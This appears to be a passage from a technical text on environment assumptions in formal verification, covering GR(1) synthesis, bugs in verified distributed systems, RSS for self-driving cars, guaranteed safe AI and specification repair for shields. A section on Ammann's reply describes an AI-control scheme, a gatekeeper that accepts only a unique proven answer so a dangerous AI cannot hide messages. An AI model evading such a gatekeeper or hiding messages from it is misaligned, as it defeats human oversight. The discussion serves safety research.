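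Control engineers use a similar method for physical systems. Ozay, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Augmented Finite Transition Systems to Synthesize Switching Protocols*, construct finite models of systems that change continuously and switch between modes, such as fan on and fan off. They add liveness properties to these models that enforce progress in line with the underlying dynamics. For the fan, the appropriate property is that the level does not stay high forever while the fan runs continuously:

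GF(¬high ∨ ¬fan)

This is a liveness assumption that fits the GR(1) form. It is safe as long as it follows from how the mine behaves. The risk is that a designer who only wants to remove the loop will write a simpler assumption that also removes it.

| Added assumption | It is true because | Real behaviour that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| A natural number that falls infinitely often also rises infinitely often | of arithmetic | none |
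| GF(¬high ∨ ¬fan) | the fan removes gas faster than gas leaks in | a leak that is too strong for the fan |
| GF ¬high | the fan is strong enough and the agent switches it on | a strong leak, or a fan that the agent leaves off |

GF ¬high removes the loop just as well and is easier to read. But if only the fan removes gas, the agent can make the assumption fail by never switching the fan on, which excuses it from all its liveness goals. With GF(¬high ∨ ¬fan), leaving the fan off satisfies the assumption and running it brings the level down, so the agent can't escape its goals either way.

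Both assumptions exclude a leak that is too strong for the fan. With such a leak, the level stays high forever while the fan runs, so the loop that the designer dismissed as spurious is a real behaviour of the mine. The original abstraction allowed behaviours that the mine doesn't have, but it included this one. Adding fairness removes it, and the check that used to fail now passes. The fairness assumption is justified only if the fan is strong enough, and the abstraction doesn't show whether it is. The designer has to derive the assumption from a more exact model that is right about leaks.

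If she knows the 86-step limit, she can directly assume that the level is below 15 after 86 consecutive steps with the fan on. This is a safety assumption, so someone watching the mine would see if it failed. The model then needs a counter, which takes seven true-or-false variables.

### Guarantees that come from the environment alone

An environment model can also be so restrictive that a property holds whatever the agent does. Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel (2007), in *Finding Environment Guarantees*, call this an environment guarantee and present it as a counterpart to vacuity in which the component being checked, rather than part of the formula, is irrelevant to the result.

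The replacement test can miss such cases. Suppose that in a model of the mine, water rises for a single step at a time and then drains away by itself. The requirement that high water is gone by the next step is

G(highwater → X ¬highwater)

Replacing the consequent with false makes the formula fail because high water does occur. Replacing the trigger with true also makes it fail because the water rises from time to time. The pass is therefore non-vacuous, but the pump does not contribute to it.

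An engineer can expose this by replacing the agent with one that may set its outputs to anything at any step, which over-approximates every possible agent. If the property still holds, it holds for all of them, and she has learned nothing from the check about the one she designed. For the flood requirement, the result would be the same whether the pump ran continuously or never.

Chechik and colleagues developed a model-checking technique for finding environment guarantees. They applied it to an earlier published verification of TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend, and found a number of these guarantees. One case study can't show how common they are, but readers of a verification of a safety-critical system would naturally credit such results to the system itself.

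An environment guarantee isn't always an error. If the model allows every behaviour of the real environment, the property is true in reality, and the engineers' only mistake is crediting the wrong component. If the model leaves out real behaviours, the property is no longer guaranteed once one of them occurs. In the mine, a two-step flood is enough to break the requirement, and the pump that passed the check may never run.

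## Certified systems whose assumptions turned out false

The pump in the flood example passed its check because every flood in the model lasted a single step. In a mine with longer floods, the pump could fail even though its proof is correct. Engineers run this risk whenever they certify an agent (supply a machine-checked proof about it) under an assumption about an environment they did not build.

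### What a proof is worth when its assumption fails

The argument against relying on such a certificate is short. Let A stand for the assumption and G for the guarantee.

1. The certificate proves A → G.
2. A is false of the environment in which the agent runs.
3. Therefore the certificate gives no support for G.

The conclusion follows, because a false A makes A → G true whether or not G is. In terms of probability,

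P(G | ¬A, A → G) = P(G | ¬A)

Somebody who expects the agent to fail without A has no reason to change her mind after reading the proof.

But a lack of support for G is not evidence against it. For example, the mine pump's controller still meets both requirements when heavy rain breaks the assumption about two steps of pumping, because its strategy does not rely on that assumption. An engineer who has the full proof can check which assumptions it uses.

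Premise 2 also claims more than engineers usually know. Before deployment they may think only that A will probably hold, and then the proof does give them something. G holds on every trace on which A holds, so

P(G) ≥ P(A)

The probability that the guarantee G holds is exactly P(A) + P(¬A) · P(G | ¬A), where A is the environment assumption. The proof establishes the first term but gives no information about the second, except that it can't be negative.

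Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a bound for a system that runs for *n* steps. If their model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent proved to satisfy its specification in that model will satisfy it in practice with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an assumption that fails with probability 0.001 each day, independently of other days, the bound after 365 days is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 0.69, and it falls quickly at higher daily rates.

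| Chance that the assumption fails on a given day | Bound after 30 days | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The agent may well keep its guarantee on days when the assumption fails, so a bound of 0.69 doesn't mean that it breaks the guarantee in 31% of years. Even if the daily failures aren't independent, the bound is at least 0.635, because the chance of at least one failure in a year can't exceed the sum of the daily chances, 0.365. The bound is higher if the failures cluster.

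The daily failure rate matters much more, but engineers have to estimate it from records because a proof does not provide it. This takes a long time for rare events. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001, they would need about 3,000 days, more than eight years, without a failure. The records would also have to come from conditions like those the agent will run in.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

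In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failed assumptions in three programs whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. Each program runs on several servers that exchange messages and keep copies of the same data. IronFleet and Verdi implement protocols that make the copies behave like a single server even if some machines crash. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which a client who can see a reply can also see the message that prompted it.

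The researchers found 16 bugs. They read the source code and specifications, compared the systems with each other, and checked whether known bugs in unverified systems also occurred in the verified ones. They also ran the programs while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors from the operating system.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
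|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in two parts |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |

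Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 16 bugs to some kind of false assumption. The 11 in the shim layer fit the argument about certificates most closely. In each, the verified code relied on something the surrounding code did not provide, and nine made servers crash or hang. Five involved communication, three involved disk operations, and three involved limits on resources such as memory.

Chapar's servers sent each other updates through UDP, a network protocol that may lose or duplicate packets, but the algorithm Chapar implements assumes a reliable network. When a packet arrived twice, the server applied the old update again and could overwrite a newer one, so a client could read a reply without the request that caused it. When a packet was lost, clients of the receiving server never saw that update, and the loss could block later updates too. The developers answered that causal consistency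 is guaranteed if the communication properties in their semantics hold. This was correct, since the certificate proved A → G, but A was false because UDP does not provide those properties. The developers suggested fixes such as replacing UDP or adding acknowledgements.

A reader of Chapar's proof could have found that assumption and compared it with the network code. Other assumptions were not stated in the proofs. Verdi's developers verified a function that lists the log entries a lagging server has missed. The function is correct, but it calls itself once for each entry, and the program ran out of stack memory and crashed when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not model memory. Another unstated assumption concerned a standard library function that Chapar used to send messages. If a message was too long, the function kept its first part in a buffer and could attach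 it to a later message, so servers stored data that no client had sent. The library's documentation didn't mention this behaviour.

Engineers can compare a stated assumption with the real environment before deployment, but they can find an unstated one only by testing the system under unusual conditions or when it fails in operation. A formula that lists its assumptions can therefore seem complete even though it omits those nobody thought to write down. The Lego forklift's designers had this problem when their controller relied on the unstated assumption that every lift would finish within one step.

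The remaining five bugs weakened the proofs without making the servers misbehave. Two of them were cases of vacuity. One of Chapar's tests for client programs was supposed to check that a photo exists whenever the post about it does, but it mistakenly checked for the post again, so it could never fail. After a prover crash, IronFleet's build tool accepted any program, including one that asserted false. Checking that an assertion of false is rejected would have exposed this bug, and the same check exposes a model with no runs.

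Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that filters out repeated requests, and the weakened program still passed verification against its specification. The developers did not accept this as a bug, because they did not regard exactly-once execution as part of the property they had set out to prove. Whichever definition of that property is right, an application that relied on exactly-once execution would have been wrong to trust the proof.

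Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol errors in the verified systems during a study of more than eight months, and found none. Of 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used unverified systems, 12 were protocol errors, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, the proofs seem to have held wherever their assumptions were true. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

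Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to estimate a bug rate for certified software in general. The bugs were also concentrated in a small part of the code that the proofs assumed was correct, often only a few hundred lines at the boundary between verified and unverified components. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this boundary that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no faults in the operating system or hardware, but they did not look for any there.

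### Cars that rely on other drivers

Engineers can rewrite the code next to a verified server, but the designers of an automated car don't control the other drivers on the road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an interpretable mathematical model of the minimum requirements that every self-driving car must satisfy. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS promises that there would be no accidents if all cars in traffic followed its rules. The rules are meant to allow assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving.

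When one car follows another, such a promise depends on the driver in front. In a simplified calculation, both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it travels 30 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, 105 in all. The gap it needs is 105 metres minus the front car's stopping distance, which depends on how hard the front car may brake.

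| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Its stopping distance | Gap the rear car needs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 30 m |
| 9 m/s² | 50 m | 55 m |
| No limit: it may stop dead, for instance in a crash | 0 m | 105 m |

If a program assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², it can prove that a gap of 30 metres is safe. If the front car then brakes at 9 m/s², the rear car hits it about three seconds later, moving 15 metres per second faster. The designer can remove the assumption by always leaving 105 metres, which makes the proof hold in more situations, but the car becomes less useful because other cars would keep moving into the gap on a busy motorway.

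*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS for this direction of travel in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and gives a full proof that the cars don't collide and that the rules are optimal. It also translates the model into Python code while preserving the safety proof. The code can run in a driving simulator, where monitors derived from the model measure how well the model and simulator agree. Disagreement can reveal errors in the model of motion. But the simulator's drivers are also modeled, so agreement with them is not evidence about how people drive.

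Data about real drivers can help to set the numbers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, cites a calibration of the rules on recorded everyday driving and an extension that allows for uncertain perception. The extension addresses an unstated assumption in the calculation above, that the rear car knows the gap and both speeds. Calibration relies on records of what drivers usually do, so the guarantee can still fail when a driver brakes harder than anyone in the records.

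People may also drive more aggressively around automated vehicles as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this as an objection to safety estimates from test drives, but it applies equally to an assumption in a proof. The assumption can be true when engineers check it and become false because they deployed the system. As with the robot that traps its neighbour to escape its own duties, the agent's presence makes the assumption fail, though here no algorithm chose that outcome.

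The condition for zero accidents, that all cars follow the rules, is stated openly and could hold in some places, such as a closed site with a single fleet. On public roads it will rarely hold for long, so the theorem is true but covers few real journeys, and the bound P(G) ≥ P(A) is close to zero. The low bound doesn't mean that accidents are nearly certain, because most careless driving ends without a collision. Evidence for safety on public roads has to come from elsewhere, or from a theorem that assumes less, such as the calculation for two cars, which requires nothing of the traffic further away and whose assumption therefore holds far more often.

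### World models for AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving advanced AI systems safety guarantees of the same if-then form. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A safety specification describes which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The world model serves as the assumption. They require it to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them.

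"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The lowest level has no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. In the middle are causal models, which human experts may audit. Above these are models that engineers have formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. The top level also has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Few useful agents can meet a guarantee that has no environment assumption.

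People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check them all. This over-approximation has the same drawback as the one in the last row of the braking table. If the set includes everything a person might do, the verifier may reject every useful action.

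#### The critics

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification but objects to papers that claim too much for it. In a later online comment, he says that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible. When they argue that it is important, they say that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees, but most of those systems work in open domains such as natural language. He calls the claim that non-vacuous, sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and says he would like to see a demonstration project.

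The other critic, Andrew Dickson, doubts that proofs can guarantee the behaviour of complex AI systems in the physical world. One of his examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous. The proof would need a model of which sequences harm people, and he thinks predicting that for a virus would require simulating a whole human body at the molecular level.

The critics' best argument is that a model of people or living cells may be false if it is restrictive enough to prove anything useful. Failed assumptions in distributed systems make this more worrying, because Verdi and Chapar relied on networks and disks, which engineers had studied for decades, and some of their assumptions were still wrong.

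#### The replies

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, as in the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. Martinez Suñe similarly answers Dickson that the specification itself may concern probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero.

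That answers the charge that advocates promise certainty, but somebody still has to estimate ε. A rate measured in ordinary operation may be too low for a capable agent, which can create situations that nobody has recorded. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and cite this as a reason not to rely on tests.

They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI only has to predict the consequences of the plan it carries out, and can correct its course on the way, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it might approve. The AI's predictions may also be encoded in a neural network that no human can audit.

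Their strongest reply is that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A million miles of test driving is evidence of a car's safety only if future roads and drivers resemble those in the tests, and the test results don't include that condition. Chapar supports this argument because its written assumption was easy to compare with the network it ran on. But Verdi's memory failure shows that a written model can still leave some assumptions implicit.

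Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. She distinguishes a sound model from an exact one. For example, a model that bounds the temperature below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, she proposes checking whether any protein that a sequence encodes could help a virus through the membrane of a human cell. This requires modeling a tiny patch of membrane rather than a whole body. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which she accepts. However, the proof would still depend on the assumptions that a virus that can't enter human cells can't harm people and that the membrane model is accurate.

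Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives a different answer for the same machine in a comment on Ammann's reply. He would have a safety board list the permitted sequences, and prove only that the machine makes nothing else. This requires no proof about biology, because people judge which sequences are harmless and the proof covers a machine that engineers design for the purpose. A proof about software is enough if attackers can reach the machine only through its digital channels, but physical tampering requires a model of the device as well.

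Ammann concedes to critics that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety in it, and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She expects it to work for electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection.

She also describes a way to limit a dangerous AI's influence. The verifier accepts a solution only with proofs that it is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so it can pass on at most one bit of information and can't hide a message in its choice among answers. Because this leaves almost no room for persuasion, she doesn't need to assume anything about how readers respond to it. But the method works only for problems with a unique, formally specified solution, and one commenter asked what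 share of economically valuable work those make up.

#### Where the work stands in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the main public funder of this research. In 2024, its Safeguarded AI programme aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a component that verifies each output before letting it through. In November 2025, ARIA announced that the programme would stop developing specialized AI systems and concentrate on tools for modelling and proof, because general frontier models had improved faster than expected (ARIA, 2025).

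In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now directs the programme, and ARIA has made Dalrymple, the programme's founding director, a technical advisor. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to the tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may still produce the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

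Starting with software makes sense if world models are the weak point, because programmers can define a program's behaviour far more precisely than a doctor can define a patient's. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much labour for large programs, but she expects AI to change that.

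If AI makes proofs easy to produce, more of the human effort will go into the assumptions. Ammann writes that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the programme's budget goes to tools that help people audit both by looking for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also notes that every certificate passed between organizations relies on the assumption that the proof is about the system actually in use. A regulator who receives a correct proof from a company can't confirm this by rechecking the proof.

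## Keeping guarantees when an assumption fails at run time

When an assumption fails at run time, the agent must choose its next output before its developers can correct the model, redo the proof and release a new version. The plain implication "assumptions → guarantees" then allows any output. Once high water and methane have coincided in the mine, it allows the pump to stay off while the mine floods, even if the methane clears a step later. It also allows the flight control system that Bloem and colleagues describe to stop serving planes altogether when the 101st arrives, even if it has the capacity for all 101.

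Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an agent useful after an environment assumption fails. Each replaces the failed assumption with a new one, so it helps only where the new one is more likely to hold.

### Noticing the failure

A monitor is a program that checks a running system's observed behavior against a formula. The conclusions it can reach after finitely many steps depend on the formula.

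| Assumption | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | no | yes, at the first step with both |
| F ¬methane | yes, at the first clear step | no |
| GF ¬methane | no | no |

The last row is the hard case, because all GR(1) liveness assumptions have this form. A monitor can never determine whether GF ¬methane holds, since after any finite run the air may still clear infinitely often or a leak may last forever. A designer can replace the assumption with a deadline, which a monitor can check, but must then know how long a leak can last.

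The mine's sensors report only true or false, so a monitor can check a safety assumption directly. Vehicles and other physical systems are harder to monitor because the assumptions about them are equations of motion. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex for such systems in 2014. It starts from a model that engineers have proved safe and derives a condition on two successive measurements. If the condition holds, the model allows the system to get from the first measurement to the second. The derivation also produces a proof that the condition is correct, so nobody has to trust a handwritten check. As long as every pair of measurements meets the condition, the safety proof covers what the real system has done so far. If a pair fails, a fallback controller takes over.

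A car follows another at 30 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, under the assumption that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 9 m/s², it loses 0.9 metres per second in the first tenth of a second, while the assumption allows at most 0.6. A monitor that measures ten times a second can raise the alarm at that point if it can detect a difference of 0.3 metres per second, about 1 km/h, without raising false alarms. If the rear car then brakes immediately, it needs 78 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so they end up 2 metres apart. If the rear car takes its usual second to react, they collide. The monitor therefore replaces the assumption about other drivers with two others, that the sensors are accurate and that the fallback still has time to work.

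### Tolerance built in at design time

Ideally, an agent keeps all its guarantees when an assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues expect this to be possible only rarely, because designers typically add an assumption only when they need it. But an agent that can't tolerate every violation of an assumption may still tolerate many.

A method by Ufuk Topcu and colleagues weakens the safety assumptions before synthesis as far as the GR(1) form allows, in much finer steps than a person would take. The resulting agent keeps its guarantees in every situation that the weakened assumptions permit.

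Under Ehlers and Topcu's *k*-resilience (2014), the agent must keep its guarantees if at most *k* violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. For example, suppose a runway can take one plane a minute, every plane must land within ten minutes of arriving, and the designer assumes planes arrive at least two minutes apart. If ten planes arrive together, nine more than the assumption allows, the last one lands in the tenth minute and the agent keeps its guarantee. An eleventh plane would land too late. If planes then arrive one every two minutes, the queue left by the ten shrinks by one every two minutes, so the runway is ready for another such burst after about twenty minutes.

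If tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, the method shows the designer every combination that she can't improve in one respect without making it worse in another. According to the 2026 paper by Georgescu and colleagues, the definition also requires the total number of violations to be finite. They therefore don't use it, since they want to handle violations that may recur forever.

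A simpler method adds recovery transitions to a finished agent. These define its response to an input that violates an assumption, wherever it can respond and still be able to meet its guarantees later. This works less well if the agent's normal behaviour leaves no slack. For example, a controller that keeps every plane waiting for nine minutes meets the deadline in normal traffic, but it already has four or five planes in the queue when the burst arrives. Synthesis for *k*-resilience would reject this behaviour, whereas adding recovery transitions leaves it unchanged.

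Sometimes no agent can keep every guarantee. For example, an agent that must answer two kinds of request, but never both at once, has to ignore one if the environment violates its assumption by sending both together. Robust synthesis requires a small violation by the environment to cause only a small violation by the agent. For safety properties, a simple measure of violation is the number of steps at which a property fails. In *k*-robustness, the agent's total error must stay below *k* times the environment's. An agent that ignores one of the two simultaneous requests and then carries on normally makes one error for the environment's one error. An agent that ignores all requests from then on makes errors without limit, so it is not *k*-robust for any *k*.

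Bloem and colleagues point out that these methods optimize only the worst case. If the worst coincidence forces one error, the agent may also make an error after a milder coincidence that it could have handled without error.

Counting steps doesn't work for liveness properties, since no single step violates them. Some robust methods therefore tolerate only safety violations and assume that the environment always meets its liveness assumptions. They require that if the environment breaks its safety assumptions finitely often, the agent breaks its safety guarantees only finitely often. The agent can't know which environment violation is the last, so it has to return to normal behaviour after each one.

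| Method | What the agent keeps | Assumption that replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened safety assumptions | Every guarantee | The environment stays within the weakened assumptions |
| *k*-resilience | Every guarantee | Violations come in bursts of at most *k*, with enough time between them |
| Recovery transitions | Every guarantee, after violations that have a transition | The environment returns to the old assumptions |
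| Robust synthesis | Guarantees, apart from errors in proportion to the environment's | Violations are rare, and liveness assumptions never fail |

These methods suit glitches, but not a mine where a new gas source makes methane and high water coincide every week, because the original assumption no longer describes that environment.

### Repairing the specification

Titus Buckworth and colleagues (2023) treat the violation of an assumption as evidence about the environment and change the specification to fit that evidence. Their method alternates between a learner and an oracle. The learner proposes weaker formulas by inferring logical rules from examples, and the oracle, a GR(1) synthesis tool, checks whether some agent can realize the resulting specification.

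1. The learner takes the trace that violated an assumption and weakens the assumption until it allows that trace.
2. The oracle checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it synthesizes a new agent.
3. If they aren't, the oracle returns a counterstrategy.
4. The learner weakens the guarantees until they allow what happens under that counterstrategy, and the oracle checks again.

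In the mine, the trace with high water and methane at the same step forces the learner to give up the assumption that they never coincide. The counterstrategy is to raise both signals together. The learner can resolve the conflict by narrowing the trigger of the first requirement:

G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

The pump must now run after high water only if the air is clear. It must still stay off after methane.

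Such a loop can always finish, because the learner can replace a formula with "true". Georgescu and colleagues require that a repair's new assumptions allow the observed trace and are weaker than the old ones, that its new guarantees are no stronger than the old ones, and that some agent realizes the result. A specification with no assumptions and no guarantees meets all these conditions, and every agent satisfies it. Engineers therefore have to check the repaired specification for vacuity as well as the original.

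### Adaptive shields

Repair is particularly useful for agents that learn by trial and error, because their learned behavior has not been proved correct. A shield is a run-time component that sits between such an agent and its environment and overrides actions that would break a specification. Most shields rely on a fixed model of the environment. Georgescu and colleagues (2025) combine a shield with the learner–oracle loop.

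A shield built from the winning states of the GR(1) game allows every action that keeps the agent's safety guarantees and leaves it in a winning state. The learned agent can choose whichever of these actions earns the most reward. The shield keeps the liveness goals reachable but doesn't enforce them, so an agent could stay forever in states from which it could reach its goal without ever doing so.

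A monitor checks the environment assumptions at each step. If one is violated, the method pauses the agent, repairs the specification and builds a new shield from it. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine for 200,000 steps while the original assumption held, then tested them where high water and methane could coincide. A run succeeds if it satisfies the repaired guarantees. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

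| Agent | Success in the test | Reward in the test | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller synthesized from the original specification | 0.00 | −821 | – |
| Controller synthesized from the repaired specification | 1.00 | −1,018 | – |
| Learned agent without a shield | 0.00 | −672 | – |
| Learned agent with a fixed shield for both guarantees | 0.00 | −747 | 40% |
| Learned agent with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | −765 | 19% |
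| Constrained policy optimization | 0.01 | −780 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.01 | −691 | – |

The fixed shield had a success rate of 1.00 in training. It failed in the test because no action satisfies both original guarantees after the signals coincide, and in those states the shield passed on whatever the agent chose. The last two rows show standard methods that train an agent to satisfy a constraint without a shield. Both satisfied it in training but almost never in the test. The repaired controller satisfied the guarantees but earned much less than the learned agent with the adaptive shield, because it fixes every action in advance.

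The requirement that high water always clears eventually relies on the new assumption GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane). Georgescu and colleagues see it as an advantage that the realizability check exposed this assumption. But it is a liveness assumption, so no monitor can detect when it fails.

The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must rescue divers before its oxygen runs out. The original assumption was that oxygen falls by one unit per step under water. In the test, it fell twice as fast once it dropped to a certain level. The repair changed the assumption to allow for this and kept the guarantee that oxygen never runs out. It weakened only the requirements to reach certain depths where divers appear, which the submarine could no longer meet safely.

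The fixed shield, built from the wrong oxygen model, had a success rate of 0.00. The adaptive shield and a shield built in advance from the repaired specification both had a success rate of 1.00, with average rewards of 58.8 and 75.6 respectively. The two constrained-training methods also always kept the submarine's oxygen above zero, but had average rewards of only 20.0 and 22.5. Each average comes from five training runs, and the standard error for the adaptive shield is 20.4, so the order of the rewards is uncertain. The difference in success rates between the fixed and repaired shields is clear.

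Each experiment contains one kind of violation, which the researchers chose, and runs in a simulator that waits during a repair, whereas water in a real mine would keep rising. Even an instant repair can prevent harm only if the harm comes after the violation. The mine pump has one step to react to its sensors, but a system already in danger when the assumption breaks may have none. Georgescu and colleagues also expect the loop to become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

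### Which repair to choose

The first repair that the loop finds may throw away more than necessary. In their 2026 paper, Georgescu and colleagues show this on a simplified bus arbiter. Two devices send requests r1 and r2, the arbiter answers with grants g1 and g2, and a third party can lock the bus by switching the variable a off. The arbiter has four guarantees:

G(r1 → F g1)

G(r2 → F g2)

G(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2))

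G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2)

A bus arbiter must answer each request eventually, never grant access to both devices at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. The environment could lock the bus forever, so the designer assumes G a, which means that the bus is never locked. According to Georgescu and colleagues, when this assumption was violated, the method of Buckworth's group replaced both G a and the third guarantee with "true". An arbiter synthesized from the result can grant access to a locked bus.

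They suggest two better repairs that keep the text of all four guarantees. The first, which the older method could have found, is the assumption

G((g1 ∨ g2) → a)

The repair uses the assumption that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. This is equivalent to the third guarantee, that the arbiter never grants access while the bus is locked. If the bus stays locked forever and both devices keep requesting access, an arbiter that respects the lock never grants anything, so the assumption holds and the first two guarantees fail. In that case, the arbiter can satisfy the plain implication from the assumption to the guarantees only by granting access to the locked bus, which breaks the assumption. The repair therefore rewards breaking the assumption, as do the specifications that let a robot avoid its obligations by trapping another robot.

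The second repair is GF a, which states that the bus is unlocked infinitely often. The arbiter can wait until the lock is off and serve the two devices in turn, so it can meet all four guarantees however long each lock lasts. The older method couldn't find this repair because it had no operation for turning "always" into "infinitely often".

GF a holds in far more situations than G a, but its failure is harder to detect. A monitor can report a violation of G a at the first lock, but no finite observation can show that a lock is permanent. If a lock is permanent, GF a is false and the arbiter doesn't have to meet its first two guarantees. Under strict implication, it still has to respect the lock and never grant access to both devices at once.

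Georgescu and colleagues' method searches more widely than the older one. It can narrow a formula's trigger, add an alternative to its consequent or put "eventually" in front of the consequent. It collects all the realizable specifications it finds and ranks them by two rules.

- If the assumptions are equivalent, the stronger guarantees are better.
- If the guarantees are equivalent, the stronger assumptions are better.

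The second rule contradicts the usual advice to choose the weakest assumptions that work. Georgescu and colleagues defend it by considering later violations. Suppose a delivery robot assumes the depot door never shuts, and the door then shuts briefly during the day. The robot could still meet its deadlines if the door shut for longer during the day, or if it also shut briefly at night, but not if both could happen. If the first repair allows brief closures at night and the door later shuts for a long period during the day, the next repair has to allow both, and the robot has to give up a deadline. If the first repair had allowed only brief daytime closures, the second could have allowed longer ones and kept every deadline.

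The robot has this problem only because a repair never withdraws a permission, even for night closures that nobody has observed. Georgescu and colleagues considered strengthening assumptions again after later violations, but rejected the idea because it could tailor the assumptions to the guarantees or require more data than a deployed agent is likely to collect. Another drawback of their rule is that a stronger assumption fails sooner, and after each failure the agent runs without its guarantees until the next repair is ready. Where repairs are slow, the usual advice seems better.

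They compared their method on five case studies with a simpler one, which deletes the violated assumptions and then as few guarantees as possible.

| Case study | Guarantees after deletion | Guarantees after their method | Realizable specifications explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | weaker | unchanged | 546 |
| Traffic Single | weaker | unchanged | 3 |
| Mine pump | weaker | unclear | 3,762 |
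| Lift | unchanged | unchanged | 21 |
| Traffic Updated | unchanged | unchanged | 21 |

They prefer their own result in all five cases. For the lift and Traffic Updated, however, deletion kept every guarantee under weaker assumptions, so their preference depends entirely on the second rule, and an engineer who follows the usual advice would choose deletion. Their method is clearly better in the other three cases. For the mine pump, deletion leaves two bad choices, a pump that always runs or one that never does, while their method finds one specification with stronger guarantees than either.

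Their paper's results list the mine pump's guarantees as unchanged, but its discussion describes the mine pump as the only case whose preferred candidates needed weaker guarantees. The discussion's account is more plausible, because no agent can keep both original guarantees at a step where high water and methane coincide.

The search is too slow to run while an agent waits. For the mine pump, which has three variables, three assumptions and three guarantees, it examined 809 unrealizable specifications and the 3,762 realizable ones. Georgescu and colleagues therefore suggest predicting likely violations and preparing a repair for each in advance. The agent would still have no prepared repair for a violation that nobody predicted.

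### One strategy for each set of assumptions

Repair starts from a finite trace that violates an assumption, so it can't respond to a broken liveness assumption such as GF a. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) address this case in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*. In one example, a vacuum cleaning robot must visit every room infinitely often, assuming that every door opens infinitely often. If one door stays shut forever, the implication holds even if the robot visits no rooms. They want the robot to keep cleaning every room it can still reach.

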